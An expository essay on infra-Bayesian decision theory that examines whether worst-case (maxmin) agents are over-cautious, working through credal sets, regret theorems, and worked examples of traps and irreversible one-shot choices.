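# Residual pessimism where learning is impossible: traps, irreversibility and one-shot choices

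## The charge of over-caution and the reply that the agent learns

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to model in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020 as part of a research programme on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The theory is built around an older idea from economics and statistics, that an agent with no probabilities to work with should judge each option by the worst that option could do. This idea has a reputation for being too cautious. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent learns which worst cases it can rule out, and stays pessimistic only about what it could never know. That reply is easy to accept when the agent can try something, see what happens and try again, but it is much harder to assess when a mistake is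 permanent, a choice comes only once, or nobody ever sees the result.

### Choosing without probabilities

The standard account of rational choice is expected utility theory. The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is (learning theorists say "reward"). For each option, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the highest total. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an option that gives 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 with probability 0.4 has an expected utility of 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, so the agent prefers it to a certain 0.5.

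The calculation needs the 0.6, and sometimes the agent has no such number. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that this kind of uncertainty is "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk". Economists now call it Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* defines it as the condition of people who can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The article describes trying to eliminate the worst case as tempting in that condition.

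A common way to represent such uncertainty is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the agent treats as admissible. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, and convex means that it includes every weighted average of its members. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that adding the boundary and the averages to a set does not change its worst case, because an average is never lower than the lowest value in it.

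Maxmin expected utility is the rule that goes with credal sets. For each option *a*, the agent finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution *P* in the set *C* gives it, and then picks the option for which this lowest figure is highest:

choose *a* to maximise min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*a*)]

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black, and the agent knows only that between 30 and 90 of them are red. The agent can take a sure 0.5 or a bet that pays 0.9 if it draws red and 0.3 if it draws black. The bet is worth 0.48 with 30 red balls and 0.84 with 90. A maxmin agent compares 0.48 with 0.5 and refuses the bet. Yet the bet is better whenever there are at least 34 red balls, which covers 57 of the 61 possible counts. The agent gives up a possible gain of 0.34 to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.02.

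One reason to adopt such a rule is that people often behave as if they already follow it. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Kosoy uses as an illustration, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually offer less for a bet that pays $100 on the second urn than for the same bet on the first, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability for red can explain this, because it would make the red and black bets on the second urn worth $100 in total. A credal set can explain it. If the probability of red lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for each bet is a 0.4 chance of winning, so each is worth $40.

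Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) provided the formal foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, which asked which preferences between options amount to maxmin. Besides ordinary conditions such as transitivity and continuity, they needed two special ones. Uncertainty aversion requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. In the second urn, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 although each bet alone is worth $40. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. The classical theory requires this for mixtures with anything, which rules out the coin toss as an improvement. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved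 that a person's preferences meet all the conditions exactly when the person acts as if maximising the minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions.

The theorem derives the set from the person's choices, so the set may reflect a taste for safety as much as the person's evidence. The theorem also concerns a single moment of choice and does not specify how the set should change with experience.

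Refusing an attractive bet is sometimes plainly right. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". A very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A player who bets wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, who has a single probability distribution and assumes that his answers have no effect on the truth, values the bet at 5 cents and takes it. But Omega can foresee Bob's answers and ask a question he will get wrong. Bob wins only if he would be right on both questions, which has probability one quarter, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid uses a credal set that contains every way Omega's selection might correlate with the answers. Every bet then has a negative worst case, so she declines to play.

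The maxmin rule treats a draw from the urn of 100 balls the same way it treats Bob's situation with Omega. The complaint about the rule starts there, because Omega really is choosing against Bob, while nobody filled the urn to harm the person drawing from it.

### The charge

In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a reader objected to Kosoy that worst cases can be arbitrarily far from average ones. The reader said that a worst-case guarantee may be reassuring, but that choosing policies by their worst case looks suspicious. In the reader's example, the worst case is having a stroke in the next few seconds and dying, and no sensible person chooses actions by how well they would turn out in that case.

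Suppose an agent can either carry on with its plans, which yields 0.8 if it stays healthy and 0 if it has a stroke, or spend the day telephoning relatives to say goodbye, which yields 0.2 either way. If its credal set allows any probability of a stroke from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 for carrying on and 0.2 for saying goodbye, so a maxmin agent says goodbye. It does the same every day for as long as its credal set stays the same.

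The reader's second complaint was that a common argument against averaging also applies to worst-case rules. Defenders of these rules say a real agent can't trust an average over its hypotheses, because the truth may lie outside all of them. But the truth may also be worse than any hypothesis the agent has considered, so the agent can't trust its worst case either.

A smaller credal set would fix the first problem. If the probability of a stroke is at most 0.01, carrying on is worth at least 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, so the agent carries on. The dispute is largely about where the 0.01 comes from. A designer could set it by hand, but a designer who knew all such numbers in advance would have little need for a learning agent.

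### Laws, Murphy and a prior

The infra-Bayesian agent is a modification of the Bayesian one. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how its environment behaves, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability that the agent updates as it makes observations. If the true description is on the list, the agent's predictions converge toward what actually happens, but there is no general guarantee otherwise. In Gelb's example, an agent assumes that the flips of a coin are independent with some fixed bias, then observes one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. By the end of a long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just been coming up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side, so the agent never settles on a good approximation.

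A real agent can only work with hypotheses that take less computation than the agent itself does. These never include the true description of the world, because the world contains the agent and other agents at least as complicated.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore does not require hypotheses to be complete descriptions. Its hypotheses are laws, which constrain how the environment may behave and leave everything else ambiguous. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a world that is an endless string of bits. One law might fix every second bit at zero and leave the rest unconstrained. The credal set for this law contains every distribution over strings that obeys the constraint, including distributions in which the remaining bits follow a pattern that no computer could reproduce. An agent can hold this hypothesis and benefit from it without having any opinion about the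 remaining bits.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post with which Appel (as Diffractor) and Kosoy launched the theory, uses the name Murphy for whatever force picks the worst environment the agent could be in. Murphy knows the agent's policy, its complete plan for what to do after every possible history, and fills in whatever the law leaves open with the behaviour that harms the agent most. In her thesis, Kosoy describes this opponent as a mathematical representation of aversion to the unquantifiable part of the uncertainty, so using it does not require believing that the universe is hostile. If the actual environment is less harmful than the one Murphy would pick, the agent does better than its guarantee.

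*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), the newest compact statement of the scheme, presents it as a repeated game. An adversary first fixes the true hypothesis, which the learner does not see. In each round the learner picks an action, the adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner observes an outcome drawn from it. The learner's regret is how far it falls short of what a player could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis but could not foresee the adversary's moves.

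The agent does not know which law holds, and here the theory goes back to ordinary probability. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent has a prior over laws just as a Bayesian has a prior over complete descriptions. To value a policy, it takes the worst case within each law and then averages those worst cases with the prior:

value of a policy = sum over laws of (prior weight of the law) × (worst expected utility the law allows for that policy)

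The agent takes the minimum within each law separately, not over all the laws together. In the stroke example, the agent might have two laws. The bounded law, with prior weight 0.9, puts the probability of a stroke today at no more than 0.01. The unbounded law, with prior weight 0.1, allows any probability from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Worst case, bounded law | Worst case, unbounded law | Weighted value |
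|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with plans | 0.792 | 0 | 0.713 |
| Say goodbye | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent carries on, and would do so with any weight above roughly 0.25 on the bounded law, even though it has never ruled out that a stroke is certain. One can also merge the two laws into a single credal set by taking one distribution from each and averaging them with the prior weights. In the merged set, the probability of a stroke runs from 0 to 0.109, and the worst case of carrying on is again 0.713. Under worst-case reasoning over everything, the probability of a stroke could be as high as 1.

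Readers of the founding post had a similar argument about a meteor. Suppose the agent gives 95% to its world behaving normally and 5% to "anything could happen, including the meteor". If the meteor kills the agent whatever it does, the second hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and so doesn't affect the choice. The same is true of a meteor that brings everlasting bliss whatever the agent does. One reader objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep a little value even under a meteor, so a maxmin agent would spend a lot of time on them. In the discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's post, the objection was accepted for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. It is wrong for an agent that assigns ordinary probabilities to two hypotheses, one that leaves the meteor open and one that nearly excludes it. Such an agent chooses the goodbyes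 only if they sacrifice very little value in the normal world, as a phone call to one's parents does.

The agent's caution therefore depends heavily on which questions are given a prior and which are left to Murphy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), which presents the first working agent of this kind, distinguishes a classical mixture, which averages hypotheses with weights, from a Knightian mixture, which pools them without weights and takes the minimum over the pool. In one of the paper's experiments, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds the better arm could also give −1000, far outside the 0-to-1 scale. The agent had an ordinary prior about which arm was better, but whether its world was safe or risky was left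 to Murphy. When only one world in a hundred was risky, the agent's median regret was 39.6, equal to the regret from 99 pulls of the poorer arm in a safe world. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4.

That comparison favours the Bayesian, who was given the true frequency of risky worlds. When 99 worlds in a hundred were risky and the Bayesian still expected only one in a hundred to be, the medians were 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 609.6 for the Bayesian. Even so, the first result supports the charge of over-caution. An infra-Bayesian agent can be far too careful if its designers let Murphy decide something they could have covered with a prior.

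### What the reply says

Kosoy replied to the reader who raised the stroke example that infra-Bayesianism does not consider "the worst case" in the sense of the complaint, because it still uses a prior over many hypotheses. One of these can put an upper bound on the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, and an infra-Bayesian agent would learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly. The theory, she wrote, "assumes the worst only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". She compared this informally to logic, in that the agent assumes the worst model of its theory and so counts only on gains it could prove.

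The agent can come to rely on a regularity without proving that Murphy couldn't break it. A year without strokes does not contradict the unbounded law, since Murphy may have held back. Suppose, in the bit-string example, that one law leaves the odd-numbered bits unconstrained and another gives them a pattern. A sensible policy places small bets on the pattern and stops if it keeps losing. Under the second law this policy earns nearly as much as possible, and under the first it loses only the early stakes. This works only if the early stakes are small and the agent can see whether it won.

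The second complaint is that the true worst case may also lie outside the hypotheses. Kosoy has replied elsewhere that a law can describe the world coarsely, as long as the description is correct. The bounded law holds in any world where strokes are rare enough, however complex that world is. This is a good but incomplete answer, because the agent still needs at least one law that is both true and tight enough to be useful. A broad hypothesis class makes it likely, but not certain, that the agent has one.

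Kosoy refuses to postulate an average case at all, and her argument starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. She argues that a common justification for the method, that we live in a simple universe, fails because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so a simple universe cannot contain anything that carries it out. At most it could contain a bounded version, restricted to hypotheses that are easy to compute. Justifying that version would require a universe that is both simple and easy to compute, and ours is not easy to compute. Kosoy therefore considers any postulated average case a false dogma. On AXRP she made the same accusation against Bayesian agents in general, because all their hypotheses have low computational complexity and so they assign probability one to the world having low complexity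 too. A bounded infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has *some* simple and easily computed properties which it can exploit.

The argument counts against using a single prior over complete descriptions. It gives less support for replacing that prior with the minimum, since an agent could instead fill the gaps in a law with the best case or something in between. Kosoy's separate argument for the minimum is that it yields guarantees. Under suitable conditions and given enough time, an agent that learns a class of laws will get at least the utility that the true law secures, whereas assuming the best case provides no comparable guarantee.

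So the reply answers the complaint about strokes on two conditions: the agent must have a law that bounds the risk, and it must be able to find out, without losing much, that relying on the law gives better results. What counts as "unknowable" depends on both. Aryal and colleagues show what happens when the first condition fails. In another of their experiments, the agent knew only that one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that an unknown mechanism could change the exact values at every step. It always pulled the second arm, and would have kept doing so however often the first arm did better. They call this correct because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive, and given what they told the agent, it is. But the agent would also never switch if the mechanism were harmless.

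Strokes are a favourable example for Kosoy on the second condition. Other people have had them, doctors have kept records, and an agent with a law that ties its own risk to theirs can learn the bound without endangering itself. In other cases, collecting the evidence may be ruinous, or the evidence may not exist, and a great deal is then "unknowable". A trap is an action or state whose harm nothing the agent does later can undo, so learning about it by trial may leave the agent unable to try anything else. A single choice is one the agent faces only once, with no earlier round to learn from and no later round in which to use the lesson. An unseen consequence is an effect that counts toward how well things went but never reaches the agent's observations, so a harmful policy and a harmless one can leave the agent with exactly the same record.

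## What the learning guarantee promises, premise by premise

Kosoy's claim that an infra-Bayesian agent learns rests on theorems about regret, which is how much worse the agent does than one that knows the true law from the start. Under these theorems, a long-lived agent ends up doing almost as well as the informed one. How useful this guarantee is depends on how well the informed agent does and on what the theorems assume.

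### Regret relative to a law

The agent receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1 at each step *t*. It discounts later rewards by a factor gamma (γ) slightly below 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^t as much as a reward now. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ puts the total back on the scale from 0 to 1:

U = (1 − γ)(r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …)

The value of a policy π under a law Λ is the lowest expected U that Murphy can inflict without breaking the law:

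V(π, Λ) = min over environments that obey Λ of E[U]

The regret of the policy relative to the law is the gap between this value and the best one available:

R(π, Λ) = (max over all policies π* of V(π*, Λ)) − V(π, Λ)

Both terms are worst cases, since the rival can't foresee Murphy's moves either.

A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero on every law in the class as γ approaches 1. Letting γ approach 1 gives the agent time to experiment. An agent that earns nothing in its first 50 steps loses at most 1 − γ^50 over those steps, which is 0.049 when γ is 0.999 and 0.0005 when γ is 0.99999. So a long-lived agent can fail many experiments with little regret, provided the failures do no lasting damage.

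### What the theorems cover

The simplest theorem concerns bandits. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a reward. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. An infra-bandit law instead gives each arm a credal set, and Murphy picks a distribution from that set in every round, knowing everything that has happened so far.

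With finitely many arms, every class of infra-bandit laws is learnable. Suppose that under the true law the best arm has an expected reward of at least *c* on every pull. The agent mostly pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, and tries the others more and more rarely without ever stopping. After enough pulls, the best arm's average can't stay noticeably below *c*, whatever Murphy does, and the arm the agent currently favours has an average at least as high. Murphy can make another arm give high rewards for a while and then low ones, but the agent leaves that arm once its average drops below the best arm's, and by then the arm has still yielded about *c* per pull. The occasional trials are too rare to lower the agent's average in the limit, so it earns at least *c* per pull on average and its regret goes to zero.

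Bandits have no state that carries over from one round to the next, but most real situations do. An infra-POMDP (from "partially observed Markov decision process") is a richer kind of law that adds a set of hidden states. For each state and action, the law gives a credal set for the next state. Murphy picks a distribution from that set, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Kosoy proved that a class of these laws is learnable if each has finitely many states and is communicating. A law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that gets from the first to the second with probability 1, whatever Murphy picks.

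Learnability alone doesn't determine how long learning takes. The published version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a rate for laws that fix the average outcome of each arm through linear equations. Kosoy illustrates it with a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Medical studies supply formulas for two of the patient's three symptoms, but the formulas contain unknown numbers that vary between patients. The third symptom depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the law leaves it to Murphy. Over *N* months the total regret grows roughly as √N, and the average shortfall per month shrinks as 1/√N, so cutting that average to a tenth takes a hundred times as many months.

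Putting Kosoy's parameters for this patient into the bound gives about 4,600√N, before counting further constants and logarithms. If each month is worth between 0 and 1, the most the patient can lose over *N* months is *N*, and the bound only drops below that once *N* passes 21 million. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem gives an actual patient no useful guarantee.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a tighter bound, which grows in proportion to the number of dimensions needed to describe the laws rather than the square of that number. The patient has ten such dimensions, so the new bound is roughly ten times smaller. The paper also gives a general theory of when total regret over *T* rounds can grow more slowly than *T* by some fixed power.

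Their learner makes its forecasts with a simulated betting market. Each law has a bettor who bets against the market whenever its forecast conflicts with that law, and the algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. If the forecasts kept violating a true law, that law's bettor would eventually have more than all the money in the market, which is impossible, so the violations have to die out. With 1,000 laws, the expected squared errors relative to a true law add up to at most about 12.2 with 99% confidence, however many rounds pass. Doubling the number of laws adds only 0.7 to this bound. That helps Kosoy's reply, because designers can include a great many laws in the hope that one is useful, and the learner won't need much more data to make good forecasts.

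Learning is limited by computing power as well as data. In a note on the earlier bandit work, *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy describes that work as a toy-model test that the theory doesn't run into statistical intractability, and mentions that an efficient algorithm was still missing. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient either. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one that runs in polynomial time for a special case of linear laws, with regret that still grows roughly as √T. They also prove that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so those are very unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

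### The reply as an argument

With these theorems in view, the reply to the charge of over-caution can be written as an argument with four premises.

1. Choices recur: the agent faces many rounds under the same law.
2. Mistakes can be repaired: nothing the agent does while learning permanently lowers what it can still guarantee itself.
3. Outcomes are observed: the agent sees whatever its reward depends on.
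4. The prior gives some weight to a law that is true and narrow enough to help.

If all four premises hold, the agent ends up earning about as much as the most helpful true law guarantees. It remains pessimistic only about what that law does not determine. Each theorem satisfies them differently.

| Result | Choices recur | Mistakes can be repaired | Outcomes are observed | A true law is in the class |
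|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-bandits are learnable | γ approaches 1 | Automatic, since the arms' credal sets never change | The agent sees each reward | It treats every round alike |
| Communicating infra-POMDPs are learnable | γ approaches 1 | The agent can get from any state to any other | The agent can work out each reward from what it sees | It has finitely many states |
| √N rate for linear laws | N rounds | Automatic, as for infra-bandits | The agent sees each outcome | It fixes average outcomes by linear equations |
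| √T rate for episodes | T episodes | Every episode starts afresh | The agent sees the whole episode | It has finitely many states and actions |

The last row is another result of Appel and Kosoy, for tasks that come in episodes of fixed length. An agent can ruin an episode, but the next one begins from the same starting state. Without resets or a way to recover from mistakes, learning may be impossible. For example, if one first move leads to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, and the agent doesn't know which is which, no policy has low regret in both possible worlds. Kosoy has said that something like "there are no traps" is a sufficient condition for learnability.

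The premise about observation is easy to overlook because it is part of the set-up. In all these problems, the reward is a known function of the agent's action and an outcome the agent sees. Kosoy and Pathak contrast this with partial monitoring, a branch of learning theory in which the signal may not reveal the reward.

A separate theorem shows that if a countable class of laws is learnable and the prior gives every law in it some weight, the policy with the highest prior-weighted value learns the class. This holds because regret can't be negative, so the regret under one law is at most the average regret divided by that law's weight. If the average regret is 0.001 and a law has weight 0.05, the regret under that law is at most 0.02. A small weight therefore delays learning without preventing it. A weight of zero removes the guarantee, and no theorem here shows that a given prior contains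 a law worth learning.

### A guaranteed minimum

Several laws can be true of the same world. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every law in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. The theorems therefore give a lower bound on the agent's average earnings.

Suppose machine A always pays 0.5 and machine B actually pays 0.7. The class contains three laws that agree about A but differ on whether B pays at least 0.3, at least 0.7 or at least 0.9. The algorithm in Kosoy's bandit paper is optimistic about which law holds and pessimistic only within each law. Of the laws the data have not yet refuted, it picks the one with the highest guarantee and plays that law's best arm. It starts with "at least 0.9" and pulls B. After enough pulls averaging 0.7, it discards that law and moves to "at least 0.7", whose best arm is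 also B. Later data do not refute this law, so the agent keeps pulling B and earns about 0.7.

Now suppose that the only law in the class is "B pays at least 0.3". The best guarantee is then the 0.5 from machine A, and an agent that plays A forever has zero regret. It forgoes 0.2 in every round, or 200 over a thousand rounds, but regret doesn't count this loss because the rival who knows the law would also play A. The policy from the bandit proof would discover that B pays more, since it tries every arm. But a policy that never plays B also satisfies the theorem, and a strict maxmin agent with this one law and a fixed γ would choose A every time.

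A designer can narrow the gap by adding more laws. If the class contains "B pays at least *x*" for every *x* in steps of 0.05, the floor is never more than 0.05 below what B steadily pays. This works well for two machines. With many arms, "at least" laws can be very slow to learn, as Kosoy found in early attempts to prove regret bounds. In a toy model by Kosoy, with rewards between −1 and 1, each arm is a point on a sphere and one unknown arm guarantees a reward of 1. Murphy gives a reward of 1 − ε wherever the law permits, so all arms outside a small patch around the best one give the same reward, and each pull rules out only one such patch. On a ten-dimensional sphere with ε = 0.01, the agent needs on the order of ten billion pulls to bring its average regret below 0.01.

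Kosoy accepts that this notion of regret is weaker than the usual one for adversarial problems, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the infra-Bayesian setting, hindsight isn't well defined, because Murphy never decides what reward the other arms would have given. The weaker standard is also more practical, because an agent can meet it. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which any learner's regret against the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

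The premise about repair is weaker than it sounds. For example, machine A might pay 0.9 until somebody pulls B, and 0.5 ever after. If the only true law about A is that it pays at least 0.5, an agent that pulls B once loses 0.4 in every later round but has almost no regret. The theorems cover only what the law guaranteed, and the agent can permanently lose anything above that.

### The hot stove

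One critic, who had worked through the proofs in detail, made up a story to show that the guarantee doesn't ensure that an agent that learns only a minimum will keep even the simple lessons it has learned. In the story, an infra-Bayesian agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, which fits its assumption that a malevolent deity controls everything it can't predict. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The coin and the sunshine together are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so it concludes that they can't be a trick. The agent has no plan for a world this good, and touches the stove to celebrate.

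A policy's value under a law depends only on what the policy does in situations that Murphy would bring about. If good luck helps the agent more than a burned hand hurts it, Murphy never produces that luck, so the agent can respond to it in any way without lowering its worst case.

Suppose each round is worth 1, minus 0.9 if the agent has bad luck and minus 0.1 if it touches the stove. The agent touches the stove until its luck stops strictly alternating between good and bad, and never touches it again. If luck alternates forever, the agent averages 0.45, when it could have averaged 0.55 by never touching the stove. Yet it has almost no regret relative to any law that gives bad luck the same range of probabilities in every round, whatever the agent does. If the law lets Murphy cause bad luck nearly all the time, Murphy does so and holds the agent to about 0.1. If the law sets a lower limit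 on the probability of bad luck, chance soon breaks the pattern and the agent stops touching the stove.

A law that accounts for the good luck solves the problem, and it can be quite rough. Suppose bad luck strikes on exactly those rounds whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1, which is about 61% of them. The class only needs to include the law that rounds divisible by 4 or 9 are lucky. To imitate the real sequence, a Murphy bound by this law would give up bad luck on just under 6% of rounds, losing about 0.053 a round, but would gain 0.1 a round from burns. Murphy would gain more than it lost, so an agent with low regret can't habitually touch the stove on this sequence. The critic considered this a real improvement on classical learning theory, which allows such blind spots.

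It is hard to find laws that account for every kind of good luck. One proposal is to add laws that limit how bad unexplained events can be on average. But the average has to be taken over some period, and an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would break any law with a fixed period, such as "at least 35 good rounds in every 100". The average could instead cover the agent's whole life, but then the law would have to include γ and would no longer be learnable. The critic's example is a law that the stove burns the agent for half its expected lifetime and then turns things to gold, which takes half a lifetime to test however long the agent lives.

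Kosoy conceded that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that this isn't much of a worry, partly because natural algorithms with such bounds follow the best policy of some hypothesis that still looks plausible. They would touch the stove only if a plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Kosoy also looked for a stricter formal requirement that would exclude the behaviour, but had difficulty because the behaviour is right under some narrower laws, such as one where a small sacrifice after good luck brings more good luck.

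This led Kosoy to give another, more tentative answer, that an agent with a rich enough prior may never finish learning that the stove only does harm. Touching it might always have some hidden benefit, so the agent has to keep checking. The critic replied that the agent in the story is past exploring, since it has burned its hand many times, and found it strange that a change in the weather should cancel the guarantee.

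The argument about natural algorithms is convincing as far as it goes, but it relies on how particular algorithms behave, while the claim that "the agent learns" is supposed to rest on the regret theorems. The argument about hidden benefits justifies touching the stove occasionally. The theorems also permit touching it every round for as long as the luck alternates, and the argument doesn't justify that.

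Choosing the best policy for a prior, rather than any policy with low regret, removes some but not all of this odd behaviour. In another of the critic's examples, the agent keeps observing Morse code messages that promise a long run of good luck if it acts against its interests, first until round 1,000, then until round 10,000, and so on. A Bayesian agent with a contrived prior that makes such messages credible could comply for about 18% of its effective lifetime, and an infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior can be deceived in the same way. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but nobody has proved that it does.

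An optimal policy exists for every prior over laws, whether or not the class is learnable. Kosoy counts this as an advantage of keeping a prior, since it lets one define good behaviour where no regret bound is possible. So when one of the four premises fails, the agent goes on choosing by the same rule, but no theorem then shows that its choices come close to what the true law would guarantee.

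## Traps: when the test can destroy the tester

The reply to the charge of over-caution depends on the agent being able to repair its mistakes. In the real world, some mistakes can't be repaired, because they kill the agent or do permanent harm. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Neither is acceptable for an agent that performs surgery or flies an expensive spacecraft, unless it can first practise in a faithful simulation.

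### Traps and expensive mistakes

Kosoy's definition of a trap starts from an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Let V(s, γ) be the highest value the agent can still attain from state *s*, on the scale from 0 to 1, and let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest value it can attain if it first takes action *a*. Action *a* enters a trap if it lowers the attainable value even in the long run:

lim Q(s, a, γ) < lim V(s, γ), as γ approaches 1

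Without discounting, the regret from this loss grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime, so a longer life doesn't make the average loss smaller. The definition compares actions, so a disaster that no action can avoid is not a trap. For example, if the universe runs down whatever the agent does, that doesn't make any action worse than another.

An action that stops the agent from earning reward for 1,000 rounds isn't a trap either, because the loss becomes negligible over a long enough lifetime. But the loss can still be 0.63 at γ = 0.999, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 until γ reaches 0.99999. Kosoy calls such mistakes quasi-traps. They matter even in worlds without real traps, because many regret bounds include a term for the largest loss the agent can recover from, so a single very large one weakens the whole guarantee. For a real agent, the distinction between traps and quasi-traps is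 blurred because its γ is fixed.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can lose at most 1 − γ in any single round, so lasting harm can only come from a change in its situation. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops the lower limit on rewards, which lets one action do irreparable harm even in a bandit problem. In the experiment with the −1000 reward, which Aryal and colleagues call a "trap bandit", both arms keep working after the catastrophe, so an agent that earns 0.7 a round makes up the loss in about 1,430 rounds. The experiment therefore concerns quasi-traps, and gives little evidence of how an infra-Bayesian agent behaves when a single pull could end its ability to act.

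### Heaven and hell

The choice between permanent bliss and permanent misery shows how a trap defeats learning. The agent must press one of two buttons in the first round. In environment E, button A leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 in every round from then on, and button B leads to hell, where the reward is always 0. In environment F, the effects are reversed.

Suppose the agent presses A with probability *p*. Its expected utility in E is *p* and the best possible is 1, so its regret there is 1 − *p*. In F its regret is *p*. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger is at least one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin has a regret of exactly one half in both environments, and an agent that always presses the same button has a regret of 1 in one of them. The discount factor doesn't appear in the calculation, so a longer life doesn't reduce the regret. The agent learns which environment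 it is in from the first press, but after that it has no choices left that matter.

Infra-Bayesian agents face the same problem, because every environment is also a law. Its credal set contains a single distribution for each policy, so Murphy has nothing to choose, and regret relative to the law is the same as ordinary regret. No class of laws that contains both E and F is learnable, and the class of all computable environments contains both. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy uses this kind of example to explain why no regret bound over that class holds for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected utility using Solomonoff induction. She adds that the problem is especially acute among other agents, because they have memories. An agent that cheats a partner can't return to a state where the partner has never been cheated.

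Whether the buttons count as a trap also depends on whether the uncertainty is within one environment or about which environment the agent is in. If a fair coin inside the world decides which button leads to heaven, there is only one environment. Either button then achieves the best attainable expected utility, one half, so the agent's regret is zero, even though its prospects are the same as with two equally likely environments.

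Suppose that under a single law, one of the two buttons leads to heaven and Murphy chooses which. Murphy knows the agent's policy but not how its coin will land, so the agent can guarantee a one-half chance of heaven by tossing the coin. Even an agent that knows the law can't guarantee more, so the regret relative to this law is zero. A designer can therefore eliminate regret by using vaguer hypotheses, without improving the agent's chances.

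### A machine that may break

A less extreme case shows how a maxmin agent responds to a trap. A safe machine gives a reward of 0.85 a round forever. A risky machine gives 1 a round, but the first time the agent switches it on, it may permanently break both machines, after which the agent gets nothing. The agent knows only that the probability of this is between 0 and 0.2.

| True chance of breaking | Safe machine | Risky machine | Lost by declining the risk |
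|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.8 | −0.05 |

The risky machine's worst case is 0.8, so a maxmin agent stays with the safe one. It never switches, because playing the safe machine gives it no information about the risky one. If the true chance is 0.01, the agent forgoes 0.14 on average in every round, even though its regret relative to its law is zero.

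If a breakdown affected only the round in which it happened, and the chance of a breakdown were the same on every use, this would be an ordinary bandit problem. An agent with a suitable range of laws could then learn that chance by using the machine.

More laws don't help in the same way when a breakdown is permanent. Suppose the agent has a tight law, under which the chance of a breakdown is at most 0.01, and a loose law, under which it is at most 0.2. An agent that switches on the risky machine in the first round with probability *p* has a regret of 0.14 × (1 − *p*) relative to the tight law and 0.05 × *p* relative to the loose one. Both regrets are about 0.037 when *p* is about 0.74. The pair of laws is unlearnable because no policy brings the larger regret below that value for any γ. Putting off the decision only mixes the same two options in different proportions.

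The agent's choice then depends on its prior. It uses the risky machine if it gives the tight law a prior weight above about 0.26, and otherwise declines. Nothing it can observe before choosing would change that weight.

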